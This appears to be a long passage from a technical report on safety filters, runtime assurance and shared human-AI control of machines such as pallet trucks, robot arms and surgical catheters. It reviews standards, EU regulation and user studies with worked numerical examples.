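The table gives the limits for a truck that arrives at each distance at full speed. If the control barrier filter has been slowing the truck since the 3-metre mark, the truck is moving at only about 1.2 metres per second when it is 1 metre away, even if the worker drives as fast as the filter allows. After that it keeps creeping closer without ever touching the pedestrian, so a sensible designer would subtract a further margin from d.

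The gentler filter also interferes with more harmless commands. A worker who meant to brake sharply at 1.5 metres has to start braking earlier. When a person is steering, Oh and colleagues still prefer the gentler filter, because sudden overrides weaken the person's sense of control. Drivers in their racing simulator rated it more comfortable than a last-resort filter.

### What the guarantee assumes

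Both filters come with a proof that a truck starting in the safe set stays there, but the proof applies to a model of the truck. Suppose the camera overestimates the distance by 0.5 metres. The last-resort filter brakes when the camera reports 1 metre, but only half a metre is left, so the truck hits the pedestrian at √(2² − 2 × 2 × 0.5), or about 1.4 metres per second. The control barrier filter also fails to prevent the collision, but it starts braking earlier, so the truck hits at about 0.7 metres per second, with a quarter of the energy. Neither filter raises an alarm, because the camera's readings show no sign of the error.

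If the designer knows the error is never more than 0.5 metres, the filter can subtract 0.5 metres from every reading. The truck then stops in time, but it can no longer get within 0.5 metres of a pallet it has to pick up.

The guarantee holds only under all of these conditions:

- The truck is in the safe set when the filter starts to act. If someone steps out half a metre ahead, it is already outside.
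- The brakes and the floor match the model. If a wet floor halves the braking to 1 m/s², a truck that brakes at 1 metre also hits the pedestrian at 1.4 metres per second.
- The sensors detect every obstacle, and their error stays within the limit that the designer allowed for.
- Other people and machines move no faster than the designer assumed. The truck takes a second to stop, and a pedestrian walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second comes 1.6 metres closer in that time.
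- The computer checks often enough and finishes each check on time. With ten checks per second, the truck covers 20 centimetres between one check and the next.
- The fallback works, and it ends somewhere safe. Stopping is usually safe in an aisle but not on a railway crossing.
- The list of failure states includes the harm in question. A filter that only prevents collisions will let the truck tip over.
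- No person or other software can change the command after the filter has approved it.
- The filter's sensors and computer do not fail together with the assistant's.

A machine's operational design domain is the set of conditions under which it has to work safely. Oh and colleagues compare it to a social contract among the operator, the public and policymakers, because it sets out when the machine has to be safe and when nobody has promised that it will be.

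Failures with a common cause are easy to overlook. If the assistant and the filter use the same camera, a fogged lens can cause the assistant to drive on and the filter to approve this. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models* that AI systems which use the same representations and data to propose actions and to evaluate them can get both wrong at once.

Safety engineers often estimate the effect with a beta factor, the share of failures that hit both devices at once. Suppose two sensors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. With a beta factor of 5%, both miss the same pedestrian about once in 20,000, which is 50 times as often as if their misses were unrelated. Pairing a camera with a laser scanner that has its own power supply and separately written software reduces the overlap much more than pairing it with a second camera of the same make.

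### Runtime assurance for learned controllers

Nobody can yet prove that a large neural network will always steer a truck safely. The Simplex architecture, which dates to the 1990s, makes such a proof unnecessary. A capable but unproven controller operates the machine while a monitor checks the machine's state. When the monitor can no longer confirm that continuing is safe, control passes to a much simpler controller that engineers have verified. The simpler controller may perform worse, or do nothing but stop the truck. Engineers call this approach runtime assurance.

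Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe this design as separating capability from authority. The learned controller may propose anything, but it can move the machine only while the safety conditions hold. The monitor can switch to the simple controller, or it can reject or adjust a single action and leave the learned controller in charge.

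*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) precisely defines two requirements for the simple controller. From any state in a certain region, it must bring the machine to a known safe condition within a fixed time, without a failure on the way. It must then keep the machine there.

Kim and colleagues also identify a weakness in this design. The filter checks whether the fallback would work, not whether the original command was safe. Suppose the worker is turning into a side aisle with a rack 0.9 metres ahead. If the only fallback is to brake in a straight line, the truck can no longer stop before the rack, so the filter intervenes even though the turn would have cleared it. A method called gatekeeper reduces the problem by also checking whether the truck could switch to the fallback later. If the truck could turn for another half second and then stop safely in the side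 aisle, gatekeeper lets the worker carry on.

The monitor must also be fast. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) presents a version of Simplex with several fallback controllers, tested in simulation and on a small wheeled robot that had to stay within a metre of its path. The method added an average of 0.028 milliseconds to a 50-millisecond control cycle, and 4.13 milliseconds in the slowest case. That still fits within the cycle, but a guarantee has to allow for the slowest case, and the paper does not explain why it took nearly 150 times as long as the average.

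Much of the recent work concerns vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, put a control barrier filter on one such model, π0.5, without retraining it. The filter protects the whole robot arm and whatever it is holding. In 1,600 simulated attempts at tasks among obstacles, the results were:

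| | Attempts without a collision | Tasks completed | Completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| Earlier filter, protecting only the end of the arm | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| New filter | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

The new filter prevented far more collisions than the earlier one but completed fewer tasks, so the two were about equal on tasks completed without a collision. Which is better depends on how bad a collision is. When Wilkinson and colleagues left the held object out of the calculation, the share of attempts without a collision fell to 76.7%.

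Although the new filter comes with a proof, the arm still collided in almost 9% of attempts. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this to obstacles the cameras did not capture, objects that slipped in the gripper, and the simulator's unrealistic handling of contact. The first two violate the proof's assumptions and would also occur in a real kitchen or factory.

On a real arm, the system twice put a banana in a bowl while a person and a ball kept getting in the way. This shows that the filter can run fast enough on real hardware, but two successes are too few to estimate how often it would fail. The system's map of the surroundings updates 40 times per second, so a hand moving at 1.6 metres per second travels 4 centimetres between updates. Even with a perfect map, the arm cannot avoid an obstacle that moves fast enough.

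Other designs address particular weak points. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a filter that makes an emergency stop when it finds no safe action. *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares what the cameras show with how the robot has just moved, which can reveal that the images are old or that someone is replaying a recording. If the robot cannot recover reliable images, it fails in a limited, safe way.

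Runtime assurance requires more than a simple check before each action. *PIER* (2026) presents a set of such checks for robots that handle objects, but states that it has neither a verified fallback controller nor a proof about the robot's motion.

A working filter also does not prevent errors that its designers left out. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave a simulated car faulty orders, for example to skip a required checkpoint or enter a restricted zone. A Simplex filter against unsafe driving detected none of them, and the car completed 44% of its missions, the same as with no filter. A monitor that also checked whether the mission was still achievable raised this to 73%. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a filter that lets a person state in words what the robot must avoid, such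 as two of the three objects on a table. This makes it easier to add failures for the filter to prevent, but a filter that misinterprets the words will protect the wrong objects.

A filter can also approve a dangerous command because its information about the surroundings is wrong. Zheng and colleagues point out that if the perception software misses a pedestrian, every later step may be formally correct and still wrong. In *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, Barak Or (2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second. It needs 0.95 metres of clear space: 0.30 for its reaction delay, 0.45 to brake and 0.20 as a margin. If only 0.80 metres are clear, it must not proceed, but the command will pass the check if an out-of-date map shows the aisle as empty. Barak Or, who heads a company called STATE16, wants a separate test of whether the robot's information about its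 surroundings is reliable enough to act on.

### Simpler safeguards

Some of the oldest safeguards, such as speed caps, limit harm without detecting the pedestrian. Suppose the truck can go no faster than 1 metre per second near a crossing, and the camera again overestimates distances by 0.5 metres. The last-resort filter would brake only when the camera reported 0.25 metres, so the truck would hit the pedestrian before braking. But the cap would keep the impact to 1 metre per second, with half the energy of the impact at 1.4 metres per second.

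Each simple safeguard stops a particular type of error:

| Safeguard | Example | Error it stops | Error it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on force, speed or dose | A drug pump rejects any rate above a maximum | A command that is far too large | A wrong command below the cap |
| Enabling switch | A robot moves only while the operator holds a switch | Movement after the operator has let go or collapsed | A wrong movement while the operator is holding the switch |
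| Interlock | A robot cannot start while the gate to its cell is open | A normal command at a dangerous time | Starting with someone inside and the gate shut |
| Two independent sensors | The truck stops if either the camera or a laser scanner detects someone | A miss by one sensor | A miss by both |
| Confirmation | A surgical robot waits for the surgeon's approval before it cuts | An irreversible step taken by mistake | A mistake that the surgeon also makes, or approves without looking |

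How well each safeguard works depends on how it is designed and where it is used. Many enabling switches have three positions, and the machine runs only in the middle one, because a frightened person may clench a hand instead of opening it. A dose cap that is right for adults may be dangerously high for a child. If a truck has two sensors that can each stop it, and each gives a false alarm in 1% of passages, unrelated to the other's, about 2% of passages end in a needless stop, nearly double the rate with one sensor. Confirmation takes time, so it suits a surgeon about to make a cut but not a truck 2 metres from a pedestrian.

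### How far a robot must stay from people

In a factory where people and robots share the floor, a robot can protect people by slowing down or stopping before they come too close. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066, published in 2016, gives a formula for the protective separation distance:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person can walk before the robot has stopped. S_r is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and S_s is its braking distance. C allows for a hand or arm that reaches into the protected area before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. Unless the system measures the person's speed, the designer has to assume that the person is walking straight towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second.

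A robot arm that moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes to a stop in another 0.3 seconds needs 1.20 metres of separation to stop before it touches a person walking towards it. At 1.6 metres per second, the person can walk 0.64 metres in those 0.4 seconds. The arm travels 0.10 metres before braking and 0.15 metres while braking. The remaining distance allows 0.20 metres for the person reaching in and 0.11 metres for measurement errors. At half the speed and with the same braking force, the arm stops sooner, and 0.80 metres is enough. More than half of the reduction comes from the person having less time to walk.

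The current international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218:2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers its installation in a workplace. iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements* lists speed limits, enabling devices, protective stops, minimum separation distances and interlocks against unexpected restarts among the topics in Part 2. According to the machinery-safety firm IBF Solutions, Part 1 now distinguishes very weak robots, which pose no significant hazard, from all others. The control system of a very weak robot usually has to reach only performance level b, which means less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours on average.

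IBF Solutions also reports that Part 2 has absorbed the content of ISO/TS 15066. It covers three ways for people and robots to work together: the person guides the robot by hand, the robot monitors its speed and distance from people, or the robot limits its power and force so that contact does no injury. However, ISO (2025) still describes the older specification as a complement to the new standard, and ANSI sells all three documents as a package, *ISO/TS 15066 / ISO 10218-1 / ISO 10218-2*. Standards.ie's *EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025) lists the European version as current. That version excludes medical and military robots, among others, so a hospital cannot use it to show that a surgical robot is safe.

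Standards are voluntary, but the EU's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 is law. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document. Some older guides give 14 January, which was the date until the regulation was corrected, according to IBF Solutions. The regulation covers the pallet truck as well as robots, and manufacturers must meet its health and safety requirements before selling a machine.

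Several of the regulation's requirements, as adopted in 2023, cover machines with what it calls self-evolving behaviour. Their control systems must not make them act outside their defined task and movement space. It must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe, and software that performs a safety function must be able to record the data behind its decisions. An independent body must assess any safety component that relies on self-evolving machine learning. It is debatable whether this includes a neural network that stops learning before the machine is sold, so it is unclear whether an AI emergency brake that uses one needs outside assessment.

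The Digital Omnibus, which EUROGIP says entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the more detailed requirements for AI into machinery law, but the Commission has until August 2028 to write them. For up to a year and a half, manufacturers may therefore have to design AI safety functions under the new regulation without knowing its detailed rules for AI. Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* pointed out this gap before the EU adopted the change.

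### Whether a person should be able to override the filter

A worker may need to override the filter because its guarantee depends on assumptions that can be false. The worker may be able to see, for example, that the obstacle is only a plastic sheet. If smoke from a fire blinds the sensors, the filter may hold the truck still when the worker urgently needs to move it. A filter may also keep repeating a mistake, as the 737 MAX software did. Many filters test the fallback instead of the worker's command, so some of their interventions will be unnecessary even when everything works.

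One argument against an override is that the worker has no time for a considered decision when the filter acts. An override would also remove the guarantee, which depends on nobody changing the command after the filter approves it.

*Robust control barrier function-based shared control for cognitive-physical human-robot collaboration* (2026) treats the person's input as a disturbance of limited strength. The robot must stay safe whatever the person does within that limit, and must reduce the person's share of control when their attention drops. The evidence comes only from simulations that use simple equations to represent attention and trust. According to the paper, a startled person may push harder than the limit, in which case the guarantee no longer strictly holds.

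By a rough estimate using the earlier pallet truck costs, the sensitive emergency brake prevents collisions that would have cost 990 over 10,000 passages. Workers who instantly cancelled every needless stop would save 100 over the same number of passages. If they also cancelled more than about a tenth of the justified stops, the override would do more harm than good. This could easily happen, because about 99 in 100 stops are needless, so a worker who cancels every stop without looking will nearly always be right.

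A better option for the truck is an override that works only at very low speed. The worker would turn a key and hold an enabling switch, and the truck could then move past the supposed obstacle at no more than 0.25 metres per second, the usual limit for manual control of industrial robots. At that speed, a worker who takes 1.5 seconds to react can stop the truck within 40 centimetres, and so has enough time to use the authority the override gives. The truck could also record each use, so that the employer finds out if the filter often stops the truck for no reason.

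Pilots have no such low-speed option. The automatic ground avoidance in some fighter aircraft therefore lets the pilot cancel a recovery in flight, even though a disoriented pilot might cancel one that was needed.

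## Experiments in which a person and an AI steer together

Unlike a safety filter, which intervenes only when danger is near, an assistant that blends its commands with the person's is always active, so its errors also affect the steering in ordinary driving. Many experiments on steering together have used robot arms, where the assistant has to work out what the person is reaching for before it can help.

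### Guessing where the person wants to go

Blending gives the assistant a share α of the control. To produce a command of its own, the assistant needs a destination. It usually starts with a list of possible goals and a probability for each. Whenever the person moves the controls, it updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | commands) ∝ P(commands | goal) × P(goal)

Designers commonly calculate P(commands | goal) by assuming that people head for their goals fairly efficiently, so larger detours are less likely. The assistant then plans a route to the most likely goal, and α rises with its confidence in that goal.

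This goes wrong when the true goal is not on the list. Suppose the pallet truck's assistant has only two loading bays on its list, A and B, but the worker is heading for a battery charger. A worker going to A would have a 2% chance of steering as this one has so far, and a worker going to B would have a 0.2% chance. If the bays were equally likely at the start, A now has a probability of 91%. The assistant therefore steers firmly towards A, even though few workers going there would have steered this way.

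*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) proposes basing α on how well the most likely goal explains the person's input, instead of on how much more likely that goal is than the others. Bay A is a poor explanation for the worker's steering, so the worker would keep most of the control. Some designers avoid probabilities and raise α as the machine gets closer to a goal, but this ignores most of what the person has done so far.

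### What a confident wrong guess does

Suppose the worker wants to drive straight, but the assistant infers that the worker wants to turn into a bay on the right, and the assistant's command has a weight α of 0.8. That command alone would move the truck to the right at 0.5 metres per second, so the blended command moves it to the right at 0.4 metres per second. If the worker takes 1.5 seconds to notice and react, the truck drifts 60 centimetres and could hit a rack.

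To cancel the drift, the worker has to steer α/(1 − α) times as hard as the assistant, which is four times as hard when α is 0.8. This may be impossible if both have the same limit on how hard they can steer. For example, if each can command at most 0.5 metres per second sideways and the assistant steers fully to the right, a worker who steers fully to the left still drifts right at 0.3 metres per second. In a steer-by-wire truck, an α above 0.5 can therefore take final authority away from the worker, even if the designer only meant the assistant to help.

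The worker's resistance to the assistant's steering is also evidence about where the worker wants to go. Suppose the assistant starts with a 95% probability that the worker wants to enter the bay. It takes a reading every half second, and each reading is three times as likely if the worker wants to drive on. The probability that the worker wants the bay falls to 86%, then 68%, then 41%. It therefore takes 1.5 seconds for driving on to become the more likely goal, and the truck travels 3 metres in that time.

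An AI that predicts a worker is steering a truck towards a particular bay may never revise that prediction if it uses the truck's path as evidence instead of the worker's commands. The AI's own steering moves the truck towards the bay, which makes the bay look like a more likely destination. *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) includes this loop between the robot's prediction and the user's behaviour among the challenges for designers.

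### The first user studies

Dragan and Srinivasa gave blending its standard form by separating the prediction of what the person wants from arbitration, which means setting α. In their user study, people directed a robot arm with either timid or aggressive assistance. Aggressive assistance took a large share of control even when the robot's prediction was uncertain.

According to *Assistive Teleoperation*, users preferred aggressive assistance on tasks that were very hard to do unaided, and timid assistance when the robot predicted the wrong goal. On easy tasks, some users liked being slightly faster, while others wanted to stay in control. This makes it hard to design how much the robot should assist, because the right level depends on whether its prediction is correct, which is not yet known when the robot sets the level.

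In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), Javdani and colleagues presented an assistant that can help without settling on one goal. It keeps a probability for each goal and picks the movement with the lowest expected cost across all of them. If both bays are on the right, moving right helps whichever one the worker wants, so the assistant can start to help before the goal is clear. The method's main simplification is to act as if the goal will become clear at the next step, which gives the assistant no reason to wait or ask.

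In a grasping experiment by Javdani and colleagues, users finished faster and with less input under one method of sharing control than under another, in which the robot predicted a goal and then blended its commands with theirs. One user never moved the arm along one of its axes, because every object lay in the same direction and the robot always moved that way. But users did not consistently prefer the faster method. This surprised the researchers, because earlier studies had found that people were more satisfied when they finished sooner, even if they gave up some control.

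### Later ways to decide how much to help

A person's unexpected command may be a slip or a change of mind. The assistant needs to tell them apart, because overriding a change of mind takes the person to the wrong goal, and obeying a slip leaves the error uncorrected. In *Robot Trajectron V2*, Song, Du and colleagues (2025) criticise the common remedy of returning control to the person when the disagreement exceeds a threshold, because a large disagreement may not be deliberate. Their assistant instead weighs its uncertainty about the person's habits against the noise in the controls.

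It also avoids the collision with the fallen box described earlier. The assistant considers several routes and favours those that fit the person's command, so that both pass the box on the same side. A further step checks the movement for collisions.

Two studies from 2026 use the operator's state of mind to decide how to help. In one, *Affective Shared Autonomy* (Liang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), 30 people operated two pairs of robot arms by remote control. The robot took over one pair when heart signals, arm movements and video of the operator's face suggested a full second of frustration, stress, fatigue or sadness. Compared with manual control, this increased the time operators spent in states classed as productive by up to 39.7%, but they performed the task about equally well. The trigger is incomplete as a safeguard because a calm operator who is making a mistake gets no help.

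*Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, 2026) tests, in simulation, a robot that estimates how far a person takes its behaviour into account. The simplest kind of simulated person ignores the robot, and more sophisticated kinds respond to what they expect it to do. The robot then chooses the best response to the whole range of possibilities. It performed better on its control objective with this method, but no people took part, so it remains unknown whether real operators behave like any of the simulated ones.

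### When the assistant doubts itself

Goal-based rules usually give the assistant the most control near the end of a movement, when the goal is obvious. But an assistant can identify the goal correctly and still perform the movement badly. *A General Arbitration Model for Robust Human-Robot Shared Control* (2020) compares three rules for assistance: increasing it as the robot approaches the goal, decreasing it, and making it strongest in the middle. Increasing assistance succeeded less often when the robot's movements were uncertain, and decreasing assistance did worse when the person's goal was uncertain. Assistance that peaked in the middle had the highest success rate, 6% above decreasing assistance on average, and also took much less time.

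Owan, Garbini and Devasia (2015), in *Uncertainty-based Arbitration of Human-Machine Shared Control*, based α entirely on the machine's chance of failing:

α = 1 − P(failure)

In one experiment, a robot had to put a peg into a hole, as a stand-in for drilling in aircraft manufacturing. It had a planned path to where the hole should be but couldn't see where the hole was. The operator could see the hole through a camera once the peg was close. As the peg neared the surface, the chance of hitting something in the wrong place rose, and control shifted to the operator. When the surface's position had a standard deviation of 10 millimetres, the robot had 98% of the control 20 millimetres from the surface's expected position, 84% at 10 millimetres and 50% at the expected position.

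Owan and colleagues moved the hole sideways by up to 30 millimetres and ran 70 trials with the robot alone and 70 with shared control. Alone, the robot failed in most trials once the hole was more than 6 millimetres off. With shared control, every trial succeeded, even at 30 millimetres, so the tolerance for error was at least five times as large. The average time rose by 28%, from 4.52 to 5.79 seconds.

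One person who already knew the system did all the shared trials. The experiment shows that a person can keep this robot from failing, but it doesn't show whether the robot helps the person, because nobody did the task without the robot's help.

The rule also needs a correction before anyone uses it for more than one kind of failure. Owan and colleagues suggest multiplying the probabilities of independent failures and subtracting the product from 1. With two possible failures at 10% each, that gives the robot 99% of the control, more than the 90% it would have with only one. But the product is the chance that both failures happen, and either one would ruin the task. The chance that neither happens is 81%, which would be a better value for α.

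### Forces that guide the hand

The robot in the peg experiment also pushed on the operator's control stick, pulling the hand towards the planned path. When the robot had the wrong position for the hole, this force pulled the operator the wrong way. The force increased with the hand's distance from the path, and it was strongest where the robot was confident, at up to 75 newtons per metre. At 20 millimetres that is 1.5 newtons, about the weight of 150 grams, so the operator could easily push against it.

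In a typical trial with the hole 20 millimetres off, the operator at first followed the robot's path closely. After 4.2 seconds the operator saw on the camera that the path was wrong, and the peg was in the hole 1.2 seconds later. The misdirected force did not prevent the correction, but this operator knew that the hole would move from trial to trial and was looking for it.

In 2015 Jeroen van Oosterhout and colleagues tested how wrong guidance affects people doing a simulated assembly task by remote control. Fourteen participants worked with no guiding forces, correct forces, or forces that led to a slightly wrong place. Correct forces helped, but wrong ones could make performance worse, depending on the size and direction of the error, especially where parts could jam. The researchers also varied how clearly participants could feel contact between the parts, and found no evidence that a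 clearer feel helped them notice or cope with the wrong guidance.

As in coupled steering, the person can feel the assistant's pull and resist it. But in the assembly experiment the peg operator discovered the error by eye, which suggests that a person can feel the pull without recognising that it is wrong.

### Copilots for brain–computer interfaces

A brain–computer interface turns brain signals into commands, for example to let a paralysed person move a cursor. The signals are noisy, so an AI assistant can help this person much more than it can help someone using a good joystick.

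In 2025 Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, added two AI copilots to a brain-computer interface that read signals through electrodes on the scalp. One copilot helped control a cursor and the other a robot arm. Three of the four participants had no disability and one was paralysed. The paralysed participant hit targets with the cursor at 3.9 times the rate achieved without the copilot, and could use the arm to move blocks to chosen places, which was impossible without the copilot.

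This is the clearest case of an assistant making a person capable of something new. But the noise that makes the help valuable also makes the person's objections harder to detect. In the earlier example, three readings were enough to change the assistant's estimate of the goal because each was three times as likely under the right goal as under the wrong one. If noise reduces that factor to 1.2, the assistant needs 17 readings, which take 8.5 seconds. That delay would matter in a wheelchair near a staircase, though it hardly matters for a cursor.

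Song and colleagues tested their navigation assistant with people using a keyboard and with monkeys that had brain implants. They report that it balanced agreement with the user, safety and efficiency better than the alternatives. In both settings the assistant had to find safe routes for a user with poor controls. The pallet truck poses a different problem, because the worker can steer precisely but the assistant may have imprecise information.

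### Sharing a catheter with a weak AI

To treat some strokes, doctors pass a thin wire through the arteries to a blood clot near the brain. Few doctors can do this, and a robot would let them operate from another hospital. In *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions*, Fischer, Robertshaw and colleagues (2026) tested several ways for a clinician and an AI to share control of the robot.

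The participants were ten specialists in this kind of treatment, one trainee in general interventional radiology and two medical students. In each run, they had four minutes to steer a wire through a plastic model of one patient's arteries, from the arch of the aorta into one of two arteries on the right side of the neck, while watching it on X-ray. The wire can only slide forwards and backwards and rotate, which points its curved tip at one branch or another.

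The AI had learned the task entirely in simulation. It received the positions of three points near the wire's tip, the target, and its own recent positions and last action, but no map of the arteries. It reached the target in 81% of runs in simulation, but in only 23% of 200 runs in the plastic model. Fischer and colleagues suggest that small errors in control and tracking add up over the long route. If the route had ten equally hard stretches, a drop from 98% to 86% in the success rate per stretch would be enough to explain the difference.

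| Arrangement | Who moved the wire | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on | The clinician, by hand | 100% |
| Direct robot control | The clinician, through the robot | 95% |
| AI advice | The clinician, with dials showing what the AI would do | 92–97% |
| AI rotation | The AI rotated the wire and the clinician slid it | 92–97% |
| AI translation | The AI slid the wire and the clinician rotated it | 38% |
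| Copilot, fixed section | The AI did both on one set part of the route | 92% |
| Copilot, chosen sections | The AI did both whenever the clinician held down a button | 97% |
| AI alone | The AI | 23% |

The two arrangements that split the movements had very different results. When the AI controlled the forward movement, it often advanced before the clinician had finished rotating the wire. The clinician had no way to hold the wire back, and it got stuck in the wrong branch. The clinicians could not tell what the AI would do next, and the AI took no account of what they were trying to do because it had learned to work alone. When the clinicians controlled the forward movement and the AI rotated the wire, the clinicians could make up for a bad rotation by slowing down or stopping before a fork until the tip pointed the right way.

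On a pallet truck, this would be a reason to let the worker control the speed if the assistant steers. It doesn't always apply, because an assistant with a reliable emergency brake may control speed near a pedestrian much better than the worker. Whichever of them is more likely to notice an error should be able to stop the movement.

The copilot with freely chosen sections had the highest success rate of any arrangement that used the robot, at 97%, but this was only slightly higher than the 95% for direct robot control. Each participant had six runs with direct control and six split between the two copilot arrangements. Direct control failed in four of 78 runs, or two in 39. If the copilot runs were split equally, the copilot with freely chosen sections failed in one of 39. The experiment also did not find that the copilot arrangements were faster than direct control or led to fewer wrong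 turns.

Sharing control thus compensated for the AI's weakness, as Fischer and colleagues emphasise, but it did not improve on clinicians working alone. With AI advice, clinicians could ignore the AI, and many seem to have done so after trying to follow it. The dials showed every small back-and-forth movement the AI would have made, which was hard to follow while watching the X-ray. With the copilot, clinicians switched the AI off when it entered a wrong branch. Much of the 92–97% may reflect the clinicians' own ability to do the task.

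Hands-on work was the most successful and the fastest. Successful runs took a median of 29 seconds by hand, 64 with direct robot control and 72 with the copilot. Part of this advantage may come from practice, because everyone did the hands-on runs last. Part also comes from the robot, which responded with a delay and gave less sense of touch. Of the 11 doctors, eight ranked hands-on work first, and six gave the lowest rank to the arrangement in which the AI slid the wire.

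The plastic arteries had no blood flow and did not move or stretch, and Fischer and colleagues counted wrong turns rather than injuries. In real procedures of this kind, the wire or catheter perforates a vessel in about 1% of patients. The experiment could not show whether any arrangement would change that rate.

### Racing with a safety filter

In the racing study by Oh and colleagues, the assistant only corrected commands that would bring the car too close to the edge of the track or to another car, so it did not need to guess a goal. The 83 participants, recruited at a university, drove a simulated racing car around the Silverstone circuit with one opponent. Most had experience of driving but not of racing. Of the participants, 29 drove with a smooth control barrier filter, 29 with a last-resort filter, and 25 with no filter.

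Everyone drove for five minutes without help, then ten minutes with whatever their group received, then another five minutes without help. Before the middle session, all three groups heard only that they might get help from an AI. This was sensible because people who believe they have an assistant may drive differently even if they have none.

The smooth filter intervened 30.3% of the time and the last-resort filter 19.7%. But the smooth filter made smaller changes to the driver's steering, throttle and brake commands, averaging 0.184 compared with 0.305 for the last-resort filter, on a scale where each control runs from −1 to 1. If those averages cover only the moments of intervention, the two filters changed the commands by nearly the same amount when averaged over the whole session (0.056 and 0.060), and the smooth filter spread its changes over more time.

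Drivers with the smooth filter left the track significantly less often than drivers without a filter, and had almost no failures of any kind. They also had fewer collisions than either other group, but these differences were not statistically significant. Oh and colleagues offer two explanations. They had not trained the filter to expect a hostile opponent, because such a filter would never let anyone overtake. Also, unassisted drivers who tried reckless overtaking often left the track before they could hit anyone, which kept their collision count low. The study is therefore good evidence that the filter keeps a car on the track, but weak evidence that it helps avoid collisions with other moving vehicles, which is closer to the pallet truck's problem.

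Drivers with the smooth filter felt more in control than those with the last-resort filter and slightly less in control than unassisted drivers, though the second difference was not statistically significant. Oh and colleagues conclude that the smooth filter does not compromise the driver's sense of control, but with fewer than 30 people per group, the study could easily have missed a small loss.

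The final session tested for over-reliance. Between the second and third sessions, the unassisted group's lap times kept improving, while both groups that had lost their filters got slower. Those two groups ended up slightly slower than the unassisted group, but again not significantly. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because drivers might have learned less when the filter did some of the work, which is a problem of training. To test whether drivers would trust a filter that was wrong, the researchers would have had to make it fail while it was on.

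### How far the experiments reach

The experiments differ in who took part, whether the assistant made mistakes and what a mistake could cost:

| Experiment | Participants | Errors by the assistant | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg insertion | One experienced operator | Planned, up to 30 mm | A peg pressed against a surface |
| Wrong guiding forces | 14 people | Planned | Jammed parts in a simulation |
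| Brain–computer copilots | Four people, one of them paralysed | None planned | A missed target or dropped block |
| Catheter | 11 doctors and two students | Frequent, none planned | A wire stuck in a plastic artery |
| Racing filter | 83 people, most with no racing experience | None planned | A simulated crash and a restart |

Only the catheter study compared the team with the person alone and the AI alone, which is how it found that the AI added little. The team reached 97% and the AI alone 23%. Without the result for a person controlling the robot directly, that gap would have suggested that working together greatly improved performance.

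When the assistant erred, people often coped, but the conditions made this easy. The peg operator expected errors. The clinicians had good reason to watch their AI, which would have failed three times out of four if left alone, and they usually had time to pull the wire back and try again. These conditions are very different from those facing someone whose assistant has steered well for months and then turns towards a pedestrian. A better AI might even make the clinicians less alert, and an experiment of this size would probably not detect any resulting failures. If the AI made one dangerous error per 1,000 runs, there would be a 92% chance of seeing none in 78 runs. Even the hands-on success rate of 100%, also from 78 runs, is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 4%.

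The lack of danger probably affects behaviour as well. A driver who risks only a restart may try to overtake where they wouldn't in a real car, and a doctor may let an AI take over more readily in a plastic artery than in a patient's. Researchers cannot ethically expose participants to real injury, but they could still let an assistant work flawlessly for an hour and then make it steer wrong once, without warning.

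## Experiments on handing control back to a person

Driving researchers have come close to that experiment by having a car drive flawlessly for half an hour and then fail to react to an obstacle. They have far more often studied an easier case, in which the assistant detects that it has reached its limits and issues a takeover request.

### From the request to stable control

Suppose a car is driving itself at 130 km/h while the driver reads a message on a phone. The car detects roadworks ahead and sounds a takeover request. The driver has to notice the sound, look up, understand the traffic, get hands and feet to the controls, and steer or brake. After that, the driver still has to bring the car to a steady course and a suitable speed. With made-up but plausible times, the process might go like this:

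| Step | Time after the request | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| The driver notices the request | 0.5 s | 18 m |
| The driver looks up at the road | 1 s | 36 m |
| Hands and feet reach the controls | 2.2 s | 79 m |
| The driver first steers or brakes | 2.7 s | 98 m |
| The driver understands the traffic around the car | 6 s | 217 m |
| The driver steers steadily and watches the road as usual | 15 s | 542 m |

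Under time pressure, a driver can easily act before understanding the traffic. In the thesis *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (2022), Pipkorn found that real drivers also take the steps of taking over in different orders. The experiments used real cars with simulated automation. All the drivers who received a takeover request managed to respond, but for up to 15 seconds afterwards they looked at the road ahead less than they did in manual driving. Sometimes they looked at the instrument panel instead.

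Most experiments report only the takeover time, usually measured from the takeover request to the driver's first steering or braking. According to Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, researchers generally end the measurement when the steering wheel has turned more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved more than 10%.

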